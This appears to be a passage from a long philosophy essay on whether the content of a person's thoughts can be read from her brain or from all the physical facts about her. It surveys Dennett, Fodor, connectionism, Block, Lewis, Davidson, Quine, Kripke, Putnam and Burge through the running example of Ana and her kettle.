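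Dennett also requires that something in the brain reads the sentences and acts on them. He cites the neuroscientists D. H. Perkel and T. H. Bullock, who discuss nerve signals that accurately encode the position of a locust's wings. Replacing those signals with random ones did not disturb the rhythm of the locust's flight. The locust apparently made no use of the information that scientists could get from the code. So being able to predict a fact from Ana's brain activity would not by itself show that she was thinking about it.

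Dennett next supposes that the scientist can also write in the script, and that she wires the sentence "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into Tom's brain. When a friend in a bar asks Tom whether he has any brothers or sisters, Tom says he has an older brother in Cleveland. The friend then asks for the brother's name. Tom may be baffled by what he has just said and take it back, or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. He does not have the belief in either case. Joan Straumanis suggested a third outcome to Dennett, in which Tom unconsciously makes up a supporting story. In a later retelling for Big Think, Dennett imagines the patient saying that the brother is a taxi driver called Alfonso. This patient seems to believe in the brother, but he has also acquired many other beliefs.

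Dennett concludes that the surgeon could put in one belief only by putting in many. He admits that this does not prove brain writing impossible, and a defender can reply that the surgeon did too little and should also have removed "I am an only child" and added some sentences about the family. Tom could learn about a brother from a lawyer's letter and believe it without knowing the brother's name. But the letter would give Tom a reason for the belief, and he would start to see his parents differently. The example still refutes the idea that believing something is just having a sentence in one's head. An observer who found the sentence about Cleveland would need to read much more of Tom's brain to tell whether he believed it.

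### Beliefs that nobody has stored

A brain has no room for a separate sentence for every belief, because people have infinitely many tacit beliefs, which they hold without ever having thought about them. Dennett, for example, believes that salt isn't green and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. His review of Fodor's book gives another example, that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, which most people have believed for years. Arithmetic alone supplies infinitely many such beliefs.

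At least some of the brain's information must take a form other than sentences. The brain could store a core of sentences and work out the rest when needed. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky guessed that about a hundred thousand items would be enough for sensible everyday behaviour. But some mechanism would still have to select the sentences that bear on a question and draw conclusions from them. If it did this by consulting further sentences, it would need another mechanism to select those, and so on without end. At some point the brain must work in the right way without looking up a rule.

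Fodor could accept this, because even a computer can't look up an instruction for everything it does. But then the observer can't expect to find Ana's belief about zebras on a list, and would have to work out what Ana's brain would do if somebody asked her about them.

Dennett's review also has an example in which not even the core contains the relevant sentence. The designer of one chess program complained about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program had many explicit representations, but none that meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency resulted from how the program's parts worked together. The example fits Dennett's wider view that a system has a belief if we can reliably predict what it does by attributing the belief to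 it.

People have habits of mind like the program's, even if it is fair to say that the designer was speaking loosely and the program had no thoughts about queens. A man may treat every stranger as a threat, and his friends may be right that he believes strangers are dangerous, although he has never said so to himself and would sincerely deny it.

Dennett himself finds brain writing much more plausible for occurrent thoughts, the ones we are having now, than for beliefs. We have indefinitely many beliefs at any moment, but we make conscious judgements one at a time, and they can be more definite than a spoken sentence. If it occurs to someone that our mothers bore us, she knows whether she means that they gave birth to us or that they are boring. So Ana's brain might contain a sentence for what she is thinking now about the kettle even if it contains no list of her beliefs.

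Reading a sentence in someone's brain might not show what that person believes. Suppose Sam's last thought is that he fathered a great artist. He may be deceiving himself, so a scientist who read the thought correctly still might not know whether he believed his child's paintings were good. Dennett begins to doubt that Sam definitely had one belief rather than the other.

### Networks with no separate entries

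In the 1980s, connectionist networks made it seem less likely that the brain stores sentences. These networks consist of many simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of different strengths. Training adjusts these strengths until the network produces the right outputs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works like certain connectionist networks, there are no beliefs.

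Their argument depends on the claim that common sense treats beliefs as separate items with separate effects. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau has two grounds for thinking that the butler is lying: the hotel where the butler claims to have spent the night is closed for the season, and the train he claims to have taken no longer runs. Clouseau may have reasoned from either or both, and we assume that one of these possibilities is what actually happened.

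Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network on sixteen coded sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It had sixteen input units, one output unit and four hidden units between them. After training, the output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true sentences and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones. The network also gave the right answer for "Cats have legs", which was not one of the sixteen.

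No single part of this network stores the fact that dogs have fur, because each connection helps to produce many different answers. A second network, trained on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", differed from the first in many scattered places. An observer with a complete list of the connection strengths could not point to the added fact. If Clouseau's memory worked like this, it would make no sense to ask whether his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train had led him to his conclusion.

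Paul and Patricia Churchland had already argued for eliminativism, the view that beliefs and desires may not exist. In 1981, Paul Churchland described our everyday talk about beliefs as a poor theory that explains little about sleep, memory or mental illness and has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, but later concluded that it did not exist. Neuroscientists might conclude the same about beliefs, in which case the observer would not find Ana's beliefs because she would have none.

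Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that eliminativism follows if the network models of memory are correct. They added that anyone who finds this conclusion preposterous can treat it as a reason to reject the models. Fodor thought the models were inadequate. In 1988, he and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a network without structured symbols could not explain why thought is systematic, and that a network with them would only be the hardware running an inner language.

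Language models have weakened other critics' objection that the network was a toy and that nobody could train one on even a few thousand facts. These models are much larger networks and can answer questions about vastly more. A better objection is that the separate entries may exist but be hard to see. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who understood the system could erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding such a hidden order in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but they think their critics must show that one is likely.

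Some critics identify the belief that dogs have fur with the pattern of activity in the network's four hidden units when it receives that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last for years, while the pattern disappears with the input and the network can have only one pattern at a time. This is convincing for stored beliefs. But occurrent thoughts also come and go, so an observer might still identify what Ana is thinking now from her brain activity.

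Beliefs also probably don't have to be stored separately to exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but he was still writing about real planets. William Lycan, whom Ramsey and colleagues quote, thinks we could similarly discover that we were wrong about most features of beliefs and still be talking about beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues answer that by such a loose standard phlogiston would exist too, as oxygen under another name, but they admit that where to draw the line is a judgement call. Clouseau's case is harder to give up than Henry's, because people care which reason somebody acted on. Even so, finding that a memory has no location of its own seems a weak reason to conclude that Henry never believed his keys were in the refrigerator.

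### A machine full of sentences

Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that it would be a mistake to judge by behaviour alone, even if the inside is hard to read. He imagines programmers writing down every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. These might be the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The list is finite because the words and time are limited. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further remark, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

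The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Nobody could build the machine, because on Block's rough assumptions it would need about 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. But Block extends the example to a robot with a stored response to every possible sequence of sensory inputs, and it is hard to see what in that robot's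 behaviour would show that it lacks intelligence.

Block would count Martians as intelligent even if their inner processes were very different from ours. He claims only that some ways of producing behaviour rule intelligence out. This challenges Dennett, who says in his review of Fodor that two robots with equivalent programs share their beliefs even if they compute their responses differently. If Block is right, intelligence depends partly on how behaviour is produced, and the brain-only observer could learn whether Ana works out her answers or only looks them up, which the observer could not learn by watching Ana.

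Block's machine also shows why finding sentences inside a system may not reveal its thoughts. It stores more readable sentences than any brain could hold. One of them may well be "There is water in the kettle", but the machine does not believe it. Fodor would agree that storing a sentence is not enough for belief, since he requires the sentence to play the right part in reasoning and action.

Suppose the observer finds a script in Ana's brain, with a grammar and machinery that uses it as Fodor describes. Nobody wrote Mentalese, so its sentences can't get their meaning from their writers, as the English sentences in Block's machine do. The machinery responds only to the form of the symbols. The observer could therefore follow every step of Ana's reasoning, and even predict the next inner sentence, without knowing whether a symbol stood for water or for tea.

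Dennett makes a similar point with a row of nine light bulbs, whose 512 on-off patterns can stand for the numbers 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, someone who learns the system can work out numbers she has not yet seen. A random pairing of patterns with numbers would carry the same information, but knowing some of the pairs would not help her with the rest. Dennett thinks that if the brain's code is arbitrary in this way, an interpreter can assign meanings only one at a time, from the part each representation plays in the behaviour of the whole system. Fodor later tried to explain a symbol's meaning by its causal connections with things in the world, such as water, and someone who observes only the brain cannot see those connections.

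## Whether all the physical facts settle what is thought

An observer who cannot tell from Ana's brain whether one of its symbols stands for water or tea can also look at the taps and teapots Ana deals with. A fully informed observer would know all the physical facts, and would have to work out from them what Ana is thinking.

### Solving for Karl

The philosopher David Lewis gave this task its standard form in *Radical interpretation* (1974). He imagines that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what every particle in him has done, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. We know nothing about what he believes or wants, or what his words mean, and we have to "solve for the rest" from the physical facts.

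Lewis asks whether the physical facts about Karl determine what he thinks, although he presents this as a problem of finding out. He assumes that two Karls who matched in every physical fact could not differ in what they thought. If the physical facts leave two interpretations of Karl equally good, both are equally good for his double too, and Karl's thoughts are indeterminate to that extent.

The stranger who found the note on the kettle did not know the family's cipher, but Lewis thinks everyone already knows the rule that connects physical facts with thoughts, because it consists of platitudes about how people's beliefs, desires, words, perceptions and actions normally fit together. He organises the platitudes into six principles. According to one of these, the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what his body does. In decision-theoretic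 terms, what he does should have the highest expected utility of his options, given his beliefs and desires.

This principle alone rules out very few interpretations. When Ana's arm moves towards the tap, the observer can say that she wants tea and believes the tap will give her water. But the observer can also say that Ana wants the street lights to go out and believes the tap controls them. Turning the tap makes sense on either interpretation, and the observer can ascribe almost any desire to Ana by also ascribing a matching belief.

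The Principle of Charity rules out the street-light interpretation. Karl should believe and want roughly what we would have in his place, and Ana has turned on thousands of taps without seeing a street go dark. In Lewis's careful version, one way of learning from evidence should explain, at least approximately, both our beliefs given our evidence and Karl's given his, and one set of basic values should do the same for desires. This allows Karl to be wrong where his evidence would have misled us too, and to have learned to like raw eel. Lewis admits that this relies on our own opinion of what Karl ought to believe, and asks whether we should instead go by an opinion we don't hold.

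The remaining principles concern language. If "Ionlay!" means in Karl's language that a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid saying it unless a lion is present, and should expect the same of other speakers (Truthfulness). A finite set of rules, preferably simple ones, should give the meanings of all his sentences (Generativity). What he is disposed to say should normally express what he believes (Manifestation), and his beliefs should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours (the Triangle Principle). An interpreter who claims that Ana's word "água" means gravel must explain why she says it beside rivers, why her family bring her a glass of water when she asks for "água", and what simple rules could give her other sentences meanings that fit this one.

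Lewis concedes that some indeterminacy will remain. The meanings of whole sentences don't settle the meanings of their parts, and where no interpretation fits perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief, several compromises may be equally good. But he refuses to believe that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still differ about what Karl believes. If somebody proved that the known constraints allowed this, he says, it would show that we hadn't found all the constraints. He calls this a credo and offers no argument for it.

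The six principles concern what reaches Karl, what he does and what he would do, and none mentions the brain. Block's machine with its stored replies might therefore satisfy them, at least in the version with a robot body. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) gives inner states a larger role. The best interpretation now pairs physical states with attitudes across Karl's whole kind, as an engineer would interpret a mass-produced calculator. If a certain hardware state normally stores a number in register 17, a defective calculator in that state has the number there too, even though the state doesn't have its usual effects. Karl could therefore believe he is a fool without behaving like someone who believes that.

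### Davidson's interpreter and thoughts without laws

Lewis was replying to Donald Davidson. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) says that Lewis starts from all the physical facts about a person, while Davidson starts only from the facts about behaviour. In Davidson's example, Kurt accepts the sentence "Es regnet" as true when it is raining near him. This is evidence that the sentence means that it is raining, but only if Kurt is usually right about the weather. Since we can't find out what Kurt means without assuming something about what he believes, Davidson's interpreter begins by assuming that most of Kurt's beliefs are true.

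Lewis objected that Davidson's method leaves out much of what people reveal by acting without speaking. If so, someone with all the physical facts could settle a question of interpretation that Davidson's interpreter could not.

In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson explains why adding facts about the brain would not have given his interpreter a code to look up. He starts from three assumptions. The first is that thoughts cause physical events and vice versa. The second is that whenever one event causes another, a strict law, meaning one without exceptions, covers them. The third is that no strict law connects events described as thoughts with events described physically.

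The assumptions seem to conflict, because if Ana's thought makes her arm move, a strict law must cover the two events. Davidson's solution is that a law covers events only under some description. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, a bomb destroys a bridge. The explosion may also be the most newsworthy event of the day, but calling it that wouldn't explain the collapse. Similarly, the law that covers Ana's thought and her arm movement must describe the thought physically, not as a thought, so the thought must be a physical event. Davidson called this position anomalous monism, "monism" because every event is physical and "anomalous" because no strict laws cover thoughts described as thoughts.

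The observer might therefore be looking at the event that is Ana's thought about the kettle, and have a complete physical description of it, but have no law that would let her identify it as that thought from the description.

Davidson supports the third assumption by considering how we might define a belief in terms of behaviour. Saying "Yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars could count as believing it only if the man also understands English, has noticed the question and means the noise as an answer. Each condition we add to the definition brings in another mental term. Beliefs affect what people do only together with other beliefs and desires, and we ascribe them all together in a way that makes the person reasonably rational, a standard physicists do not need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Davidson's remarks on rationality "loose ruminations", and they fall well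 short of a proof.

If Davidson's argument works, it rules out an exceptionless dictionary from brain states to thoughts. Such a dictionary would have been the best hope for an observer who saw only Ana's brain, but an observer who knew all the physical facts could still interpret Ana as a whole, as Davidson's interpreter does. Similarly, no strict law connects earthquakes, described as earthquakes, with the movements of particles, yet someone who knew where every rock had gone would know that there had been an earthquake. Davidson also accepts that the mental depends on the physical, so that two events alike in all physical respects could not differ mentally. Jaegwon Kim objected that this dependence already amounts to a set of laws, since anybody exactly like Ana in surroundings exactly like hers would have to think what she thinks. But such a generalisation would be as long as a full description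 of Ana's world, and we could not use it to work out what her brother thinks.

### A rabbit and its parts

Davidson and Lewis both took up a problem that W. V. Quine posed in *Word and Object* (1960). In it, a linguist visits people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and finds that people assent to the word when, and only when, a rabbit is present. But whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached parts of a rabbit, and so is a brief stage in a rabbit's history. Speakers would assent on the same occasions if "gavagai" meant one of those.

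Pointing doesn't settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part", because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of it. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first he has to translate the local expression for "is the same as". If he translates it as "belongs to the same animal as", "gavagai" could still mean "rabbit part".

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine's thesis is that there can never be one uniquely correct way of determining what people mean and believe. Quine thought that physicists also have to choose between theories that fit all their observations. But in his view, even the whole truth about physics would not settle which translation is correct, and there would be nothing further for a translation to be right or wrong about.

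Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that we should look at how words combine. If "gavagai" means a rabbit part, then "white gavagai" should apply to a brown rabbit with one white foot, but speakers may refuse to use it there. A defender of the rabbit-part translation can say that "white" means "part of a white animal", but that fails when people discuss white feet. The defender then needs one meaning of "white" with "gavagai" and another elsewhere, and Lewis's demand for simple rules counts against this. Evans's reply makes the rabbit example much less convincing, so other philosophers have used a method that produces rival interpretations of any language and works equally neatly in each.

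### Shuffling a kettle, a jug and a mug

Suppose Ana's language is about only three objects, a kettle, a jug and a mug. The kettle is full and the other two are empty. The kettle is the heaviest and the mug the lightest.

On the ordinary interpretation, her phrase "the kettle" refers to the kettle, and so on. The rival interpretation shifts every reference by one, so "the kettle" refers to the jug, "the jug" to the mug, and "the mug" to the kettle. It shifts the predicates in the same way. "Is full" applies to the jug instead of the kettle. "Is heavier than" holds of the pairs jug and mug, mug and kettle, and jug and kettle, instead of kettle and jug, jug and mug, and kettle and mug.

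| Ana's sentence | Ordinary interpretation | Shuffled interpretation | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle is full | "Is full" applies to the kettle | "Is full" applies to the jug | True |
| The jug is full | "Is full" does not apply to the jug | "Is full" does not apply to the mug | False |
| The mug is full | "Is full" does not apply to the mug | "Is full" does not apply to the kettle | False |
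| The kettle is heavier than the mug | The pair kettle and mug is on the list | The pair jug and kettle is on the list | True |
| The mug is heavier than the jug | The pair mug and jug is not on the list | The pair kettle and mug is not on the list | False |
| Everything is full | Two objects are exceptions | Two objects are exceptions | False |

Any such shuffle preserves the truth value of every sentence. If the shuffle puts an object p(x) in place of x, a name that referred to x now refers to p(x), and a predicate that applied to x now applies to p(x). The new object is therefore on the predicate's new list exactly when the old object was on the old list, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not", "and" or "if" also keep theirs, because their truth depends on the truth of their parts. So do sentences with "everything" or "something", because the shuffle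 uses each object exactly once. With three objects there are five shuffled interpretations, and with more objects there are many more.

The two interpretations still make the same sentences true when the facts change, so waiting does not help the observer choose between them. On the shuffled interpretation, "is full" applies to whatever comes one place after a full thing. Suppose Ana pours the water from the kettle into the mug. "The mug is full" becomes true on both interpretations, because on the shuffled one "the mug" refers to the kettle, which comes one place after the mug. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam extended the argument to every possible situation, with an interpretation on which people who talk about cats on mats are often referring to cherries on trees. Speakers would accept exactly the same sentences in the same circumstances on either interpretation.

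If Ana thinks in inner sentences, as Fodor believed, the argument applies to her inner symbols too. It casts doubt on the claim that part of her thought is about the kettle and not the jug. It doesn't change when her whole thought is true, which is still when the kettle is full and not when it is empty. Lewis had already conceded that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't settle the meanings of their parts. Davidson was also untroubled, because he regarded reference as a device theorists use to work out when sentences are true. Many people will find this hard to accept, because nothing about Ana's thought seems clearer than that it is about the kettle.

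### Plus and quus

The shuffle raises no doubt about the content of whole thoughts, but an argument in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) does. Suppose Ana has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called quus, which gives the sum of x and y if both are less than 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

Someone asks Ana for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus, a function that gives 5 for these numbers, so to use the word as before she should answer 5. The suggestion seems absurd, but if it is false, some fact about Ana must make it false. Quine had considered only behavioural evidence. Kripke allowed any fact, including facts about Ana's mind, and claimed that even God could not look into her mind and find one that settles what she meant.

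Her past answers are no help, because they all involved numbers below 57, where the two functions agree. Perhaps she once gave herself an instruction, such as "To add two numbers, count out a heap for each, push the heaps together and count the result." The sceptic asks what she meant by "count". She may have meant quount, which is the same as counting except that the result is 5 if one of the heaps contained 57 or more things. Any further instruction she uses to explain the first will raise the same question.

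An image or a feeling might have accompanied her use of "plus", such as a picture of two rows of beads sliding together or a tingle special to addition. But neither gives an answer for 68 and 57, and she could apply the picture in more than one way. Philip Goff has since asked whether meaning plus could feel different from meaning quus.

The most promising reply is that Ana was disposed to say 125 all along, even though nobody had asked. Kripke objects first that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum, though "plus" is supposed to cover them. She is also disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, her dispositions fit a function that includes those wrong answers, yet we want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong. Finally, a disposition is a fact about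 what she will say, whereas what she meant is supposed to settle what she should say.

A defender can reply that scientists idealise all the time, and that we should ask what Ana would say if she had unlimited memory and no lapses. But he has to say which changes to her brain would remove lapses and which would give her a new rule. If he picks the changes that make her answer with the sum, he has assumed that she means plus. Also, no one knows how a person with a brain vastly larger than a human one would answer.

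Lewis's example of calculators suggests a better treatment of mistakes. If a state normally leads people to give the sum, Ana may be in that state and still make a mistake, like a faulty machine. This doesn't cover mistakes that nearly everyone makes, or numbers too long for anyone to add. Relying on what is normal in a population may also be too permissive. *Of Mice and Madmen* argues that Lewis's way of defining mental states allows anybody to be interpreted as having any consistent set of beliefs and desires.

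Kripke argues that we can't favor plus on the grounds that it is the simpler hypothesis, because simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only when there is a fact for them to be about.

### Looking for another constraint

Lewis had committed to treating any such result as a sign of a missing constraint, and he proposed one in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that some properties are more natural than others. All electrons resemble one another in their charge, but things that are either full or owned by a dentist may have nothing else in common. On his proposal, if two interpretations fit a person equally well, the correct one is the one that gives her thoughts about more natural properties. Lewis took this naturalness to be part of what makes an interpretation correct, rather than just evidence for some further fact.

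This deals quite well with the shuffle and with quus. Coming one place after a full thing is a much odder property than being full, and quus, unlike addition, does not continue in the same way past 57. It is less obvious that a physicist would find rabbits more natural than stages of rabbits, and kettles are not very natural either. Lewis thought we could rank such properties by how long it would take to define them in terms of the perfectly natural ones, but nobody has written out these definitions for kettles and the rival candidates to compare their lengths.

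Others say that "the kettle" refers to the kettle because Ana uses the phrase as a result of seeing and handling it. Putnam thought the sceptic could answer this by reinterpreting the word "causes" like any other. Lewis replied in 1984 that, on this proposal, reference depends on causation itself, not on how anyone interprets the sentence stating the proposal. That seems right. Causal connections also explain why, in Putnam's Twin Earth story, someone who lives among a different liquid that looks like water has thoughts about that liquid.

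The harder problem is that a brain state has too many causal connections. Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, imagines a planet where every object is black or white and has a smaller object sealed inside. A very fast chemical process keeps the inner object red when the outer one is black, and green when it is white. When someone looks at a black object, one causal relation links their brain state to the black surface, and a slightly different one links it to the red core. Somebody could insist that one of these relations just is representation, but Pautz, borrowing a phrase from Putnam, says this would be a "surd metaphysical fact". He is writing about conscious experience, where he thinks real indeterminacy makes no sense, and he leaves open whether thought might be indeterminate. In the case of plus, there is no causal connection at all, because numbers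 don't cause anything.

Robert Williams tries to combine these ideas in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). On his account, states involved in perception and action get their content from what they have the function of responding to or bringing about. Beliefs and desires then get theirs from the interpretation that makes the person most reasonable, given what she perceives and does. The content of public language is explained last. Chalmers cites Williams as an example of a growing tendency to combine theories based on information, which work well for perception, with theories based on use, which suit abstract ideas but often leave content indeterminate.

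Williams requires more of a reasonable person than consistency. Somebody who adds apples and bus fares all her life has no reason to follow a rule that changes at 57, so Ana is more reasonable if she means plus. The requirement also excludes an interpretation on which Ana has ordinary beliefs about everything within reach and none about anything further away. Her movements would make just as much sense on that interpretation, but she would be ignoring good evidence that the world extends beyond her reach. This reply comes closer than the earlier ones to how people interpret each other, but it relies heavily on facts about what is reasonable, which don't appear in any physicist's description of Ana.

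A shorter reply is that meaning plus is a basic kind of fact, which we can't explain in other terms. Kripke thought this reply desperate because it left the nature of such a state completely mysterious. Paul Boghossian defended it in 1989, arguing partly that all the proposed explanations fail and that we can't coherently deny that anybody means anything. A fact can be real even if nobody can analyse it. But the reply doesn't explain how a finite state of Ana's could cover infinitely many sums, which is what the sceptic asked.

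### Patterns without a deeper fact

Perhaps we should stop looking for a fact that selects one interpretation. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that beliefs are patterns we find by taking the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do from the beliefs and goals we ascribe to it. We can easily predict that someone will duck when a brick comes at him if we suppose that he sees it and doesn't want it to hit him, but the task is hopeless if we have to follow every photon and nerve cell.

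Dennett has a test for when a pattern is real. A picture might have 900 dots in rows that mostly alternate ten black and ten white, with some dots the wrong colour. We could list the colour of every dot, or state the rule and list the exceptions. If the second description is shorter, the pattern is real by his test, whether or not anyone notices it.

His example from the Game of Life shows how someone could see everything and still miss such a pattern. In this game, cells on a grid turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The whole grid is visible, and anybody can calculate its next state exactly. People have proved that a large enough arrangement of cells could work as a computer, so it could play chess. An observer of its trillions of cells could predict each of them without suspecting that the arrangement was playing chess. If she did suspect it, she could predict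 a great deal by thinking about good moves.

Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. This kind of indeterminacy is harmless because the two readings are compatible. Dennett thinks rival interpretations can conflict more seriously than that. He imagines that Brown and Jones have each interpreted what Ella believes and wants. They mostly agree, and both predict her behavior well, but each treats as noise some of what the other treats as pattern. Brown expects Ella to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can count it as one of the errors he had allowed for, as Brown did when she ordered steak instead of lobster. Over the years neither predicts her better than the other, and Dennett holds that no deeper fact makes one of them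 right about what Ella believed.

This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict what Ella will do, but her family would want to know whether she had meant to die. Dennett's conclusion also depends on her brain containing nothing like Fodor's inner sentences, since such sentences might favour one interpretation. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) suggests a stricter test than Dennett's, under which a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program could compute a faithful interpretation of it. This test should rule out contrived interpretations, but the programs that compute Brown's and Jones's interpretations might both be short.

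### What she would know and what Ana would know

If Lewis or Williams is right, the fully informed observer can know what Ana is thinking, except where several compromises are equally good. But the observer also needs to know which properties are natural, or what it is reasonable to believe and want. Lewis thought physicists discover the natural properties, so she would already know them. A list of particles does not include what is reasonable, but the observer is a thinker herself and can judge that as well as anyone.

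If Quine or Dennett is right, the observer knows all there is to know even when she can't single out one content as correct, much as someone who knows the number of hairs on a man's head may find no answer to whether he is bald. Lewis suggests in his postscripts that when several interpretations of Karl tie, we can credit him only with what they all agree on or, more daringly, with everything that any of them ascribes to him. On the cautious policy, the observer could still report that Ana believes something that is true if there is water in the kettle and false if there isn't. Kripke's sceptic leaves her with less to report, but she misses no fact about what Ana means, because he holds that there isn't one. She can still know what Kripke puts in its place, which is that Ana's answers agree with her community's well enough for people to say that she means plus.

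If meaning is a basic fact that could vary while everything physical stayed the same, an observer who knows every physical fact still misses something. But someone who thinks facts about meaning are basic need not accept that they could vary in this way. They can hold that the physical facts fix what Ana means, although no reasoning leads from those facts to her meaning. The observer would then know every physical fact and still be unable to work out what she is thinking.

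Indeterminacy would affect Ana as well as the observer, because if no fact settles which object her thought is about, she has no private knowledge of the answer either. She may say or think that by "kettle" she means kettles, but a shuffled interpretation can make that sentence true too, by also shuffling what "means" applies to. Someone who is sure that Ana does know must therefore hold that a fact settles it, and would still have to show that the fully informed observer couldn't find that fact.

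## How surroundings and history fix what a thought is about

If some fact settles what Ana's thought is about, part of that fact may lie outside her head. Externalism is the view that the content of a thought depends partly on things outside the thinker, such as what comes out of her taps and how her neighbours use their words. Its supporters mainly use thought experiments about people who are the same on the inside but think different things.

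### The same brain and a different liquid

Hilary Putnam published the best known of these stories in 1975. He imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its rivers and kettles looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water", but it is a different compound from H2O, with a long formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. Suppose Ana has a double there, Twin Ana. When Ana thinks there is water in the kettle, the same cells fire in Twin Ana's brain and the same words go through her mind.

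Neither woman knows any chemistry or could tell the two liquids apart. Yet each woman's thought is about the liquid she has drunk all her life, which is H2O for Ana and XYZ for Twin Ana. If someone secretly filled both kettles with H2O, Ana's thought would be true and Twin Ana's would be false.

One might object that people who know no chemistry use "water" for any clear, drinkable liquid, so both women think the same thing. Putnam answers that someone who points to a glass and says "This is water" means that other things count as water if they are the same liquid as this. It may take centuries to discover what makes two samples the same liquid. If people on Earth in 1750 had come across XYZ and called it "water", they would have been mistaken. Putnam's answer is convincing for gold, because buyers care about more than its looks. It is less clear for water, since tap water contains different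 impurities in different towns, and nobody has settled how much difference would make it another liquid.

Putnam's conclusion was about the meanings of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes how other philosophers extended it to thoughts. If the content of a thought determines what it refers to, then thoughts that refer to different liquids can't have the same content.

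A human brain is mostly water, so Twin Ana's brain would be mostly XYZ and could not be an exact copy of Ana's. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. Suppose pots and pans on Twin Earth are made of molybdenum instead of aluminium, only an expert could tell the two metals apart, and their names are switched. When Ana thinks that her kettle is aluminium, Twin Ana has a thought about molybdenum, yet their brains need not differ.

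Similar cases occur on Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that the salad leaf the British call "chicory" is what Americans call "endive", and vice versa. When a Briton and an American who can't tell the two leaves apart each think that chicory is delicious, they may be alike inside in every relevant way, but they are thinking about different leaves. Some philosophers, including John Searle and Tim Crane, reject such arguments.

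### Burge's patient

In the chicory case, what a person thinks about depends on how other people use a word. Tyler Burge (1979) based an argument on this kind of dependence in *Individualism and the mental*. He describes a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. The man knows that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and thinks that it is better than liver cancer. He also thinks that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

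Burge then imagines the same man's life going differently in one respect. From his birth until he first reports his fear to the doctor, everything in his body happens as before. He has the same diseases, hears the same words and feels the same pains. But in this version, the standard use of "arthritis" among doctors and in dictionaries also covers various other rheumatoid ailments, including the trouble in his thigh.

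Burge concludes that the man in the second version has no beliefs about arthritis. He has no word that means arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which may well be true. His thoughts differ from those in the first version, although his body is the same.

Someone might reply that in both versions the man has his own notion of arthritis, which includes the thigh. His belief about his thigh would then be true both times, and in the first version he would be wrong only about how other people use the word. But then he should tell the doctor that he was right by his own definition. Instead he accepts the correction, as most people would, presumably because he meant the disease that doctors call arthritis. This favours Burge but is not conclusive, since he may have adopted the doctor's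 notion only when he accepted the correction.

### What follows for the two observers

If externalism is true, the observer who sees only the patient's brain cannot know the content of thoughts like these. Her record of the brain would be the same in both versions of the story, so any method that used only that record would give the same answer both times and be wrong at least once. She might guess correctly, but a better scanner would not improve her chances.

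Thoughts can still take place in the head even if surroundings and history fix what they are about. Davidson considered a comparison with sunburn, which is a condition of the skin but has to come from the sun. A doctor who examined only the skin could not distinguish it from an identical burn with another cause. *Foundations of Mind*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's essays, criticises Putnam's slogan that meanings "ain't in the head" on similar grounds. According to the review, Burge shows that meanings are in the head, although it takes something outside to make them the meanings they are.

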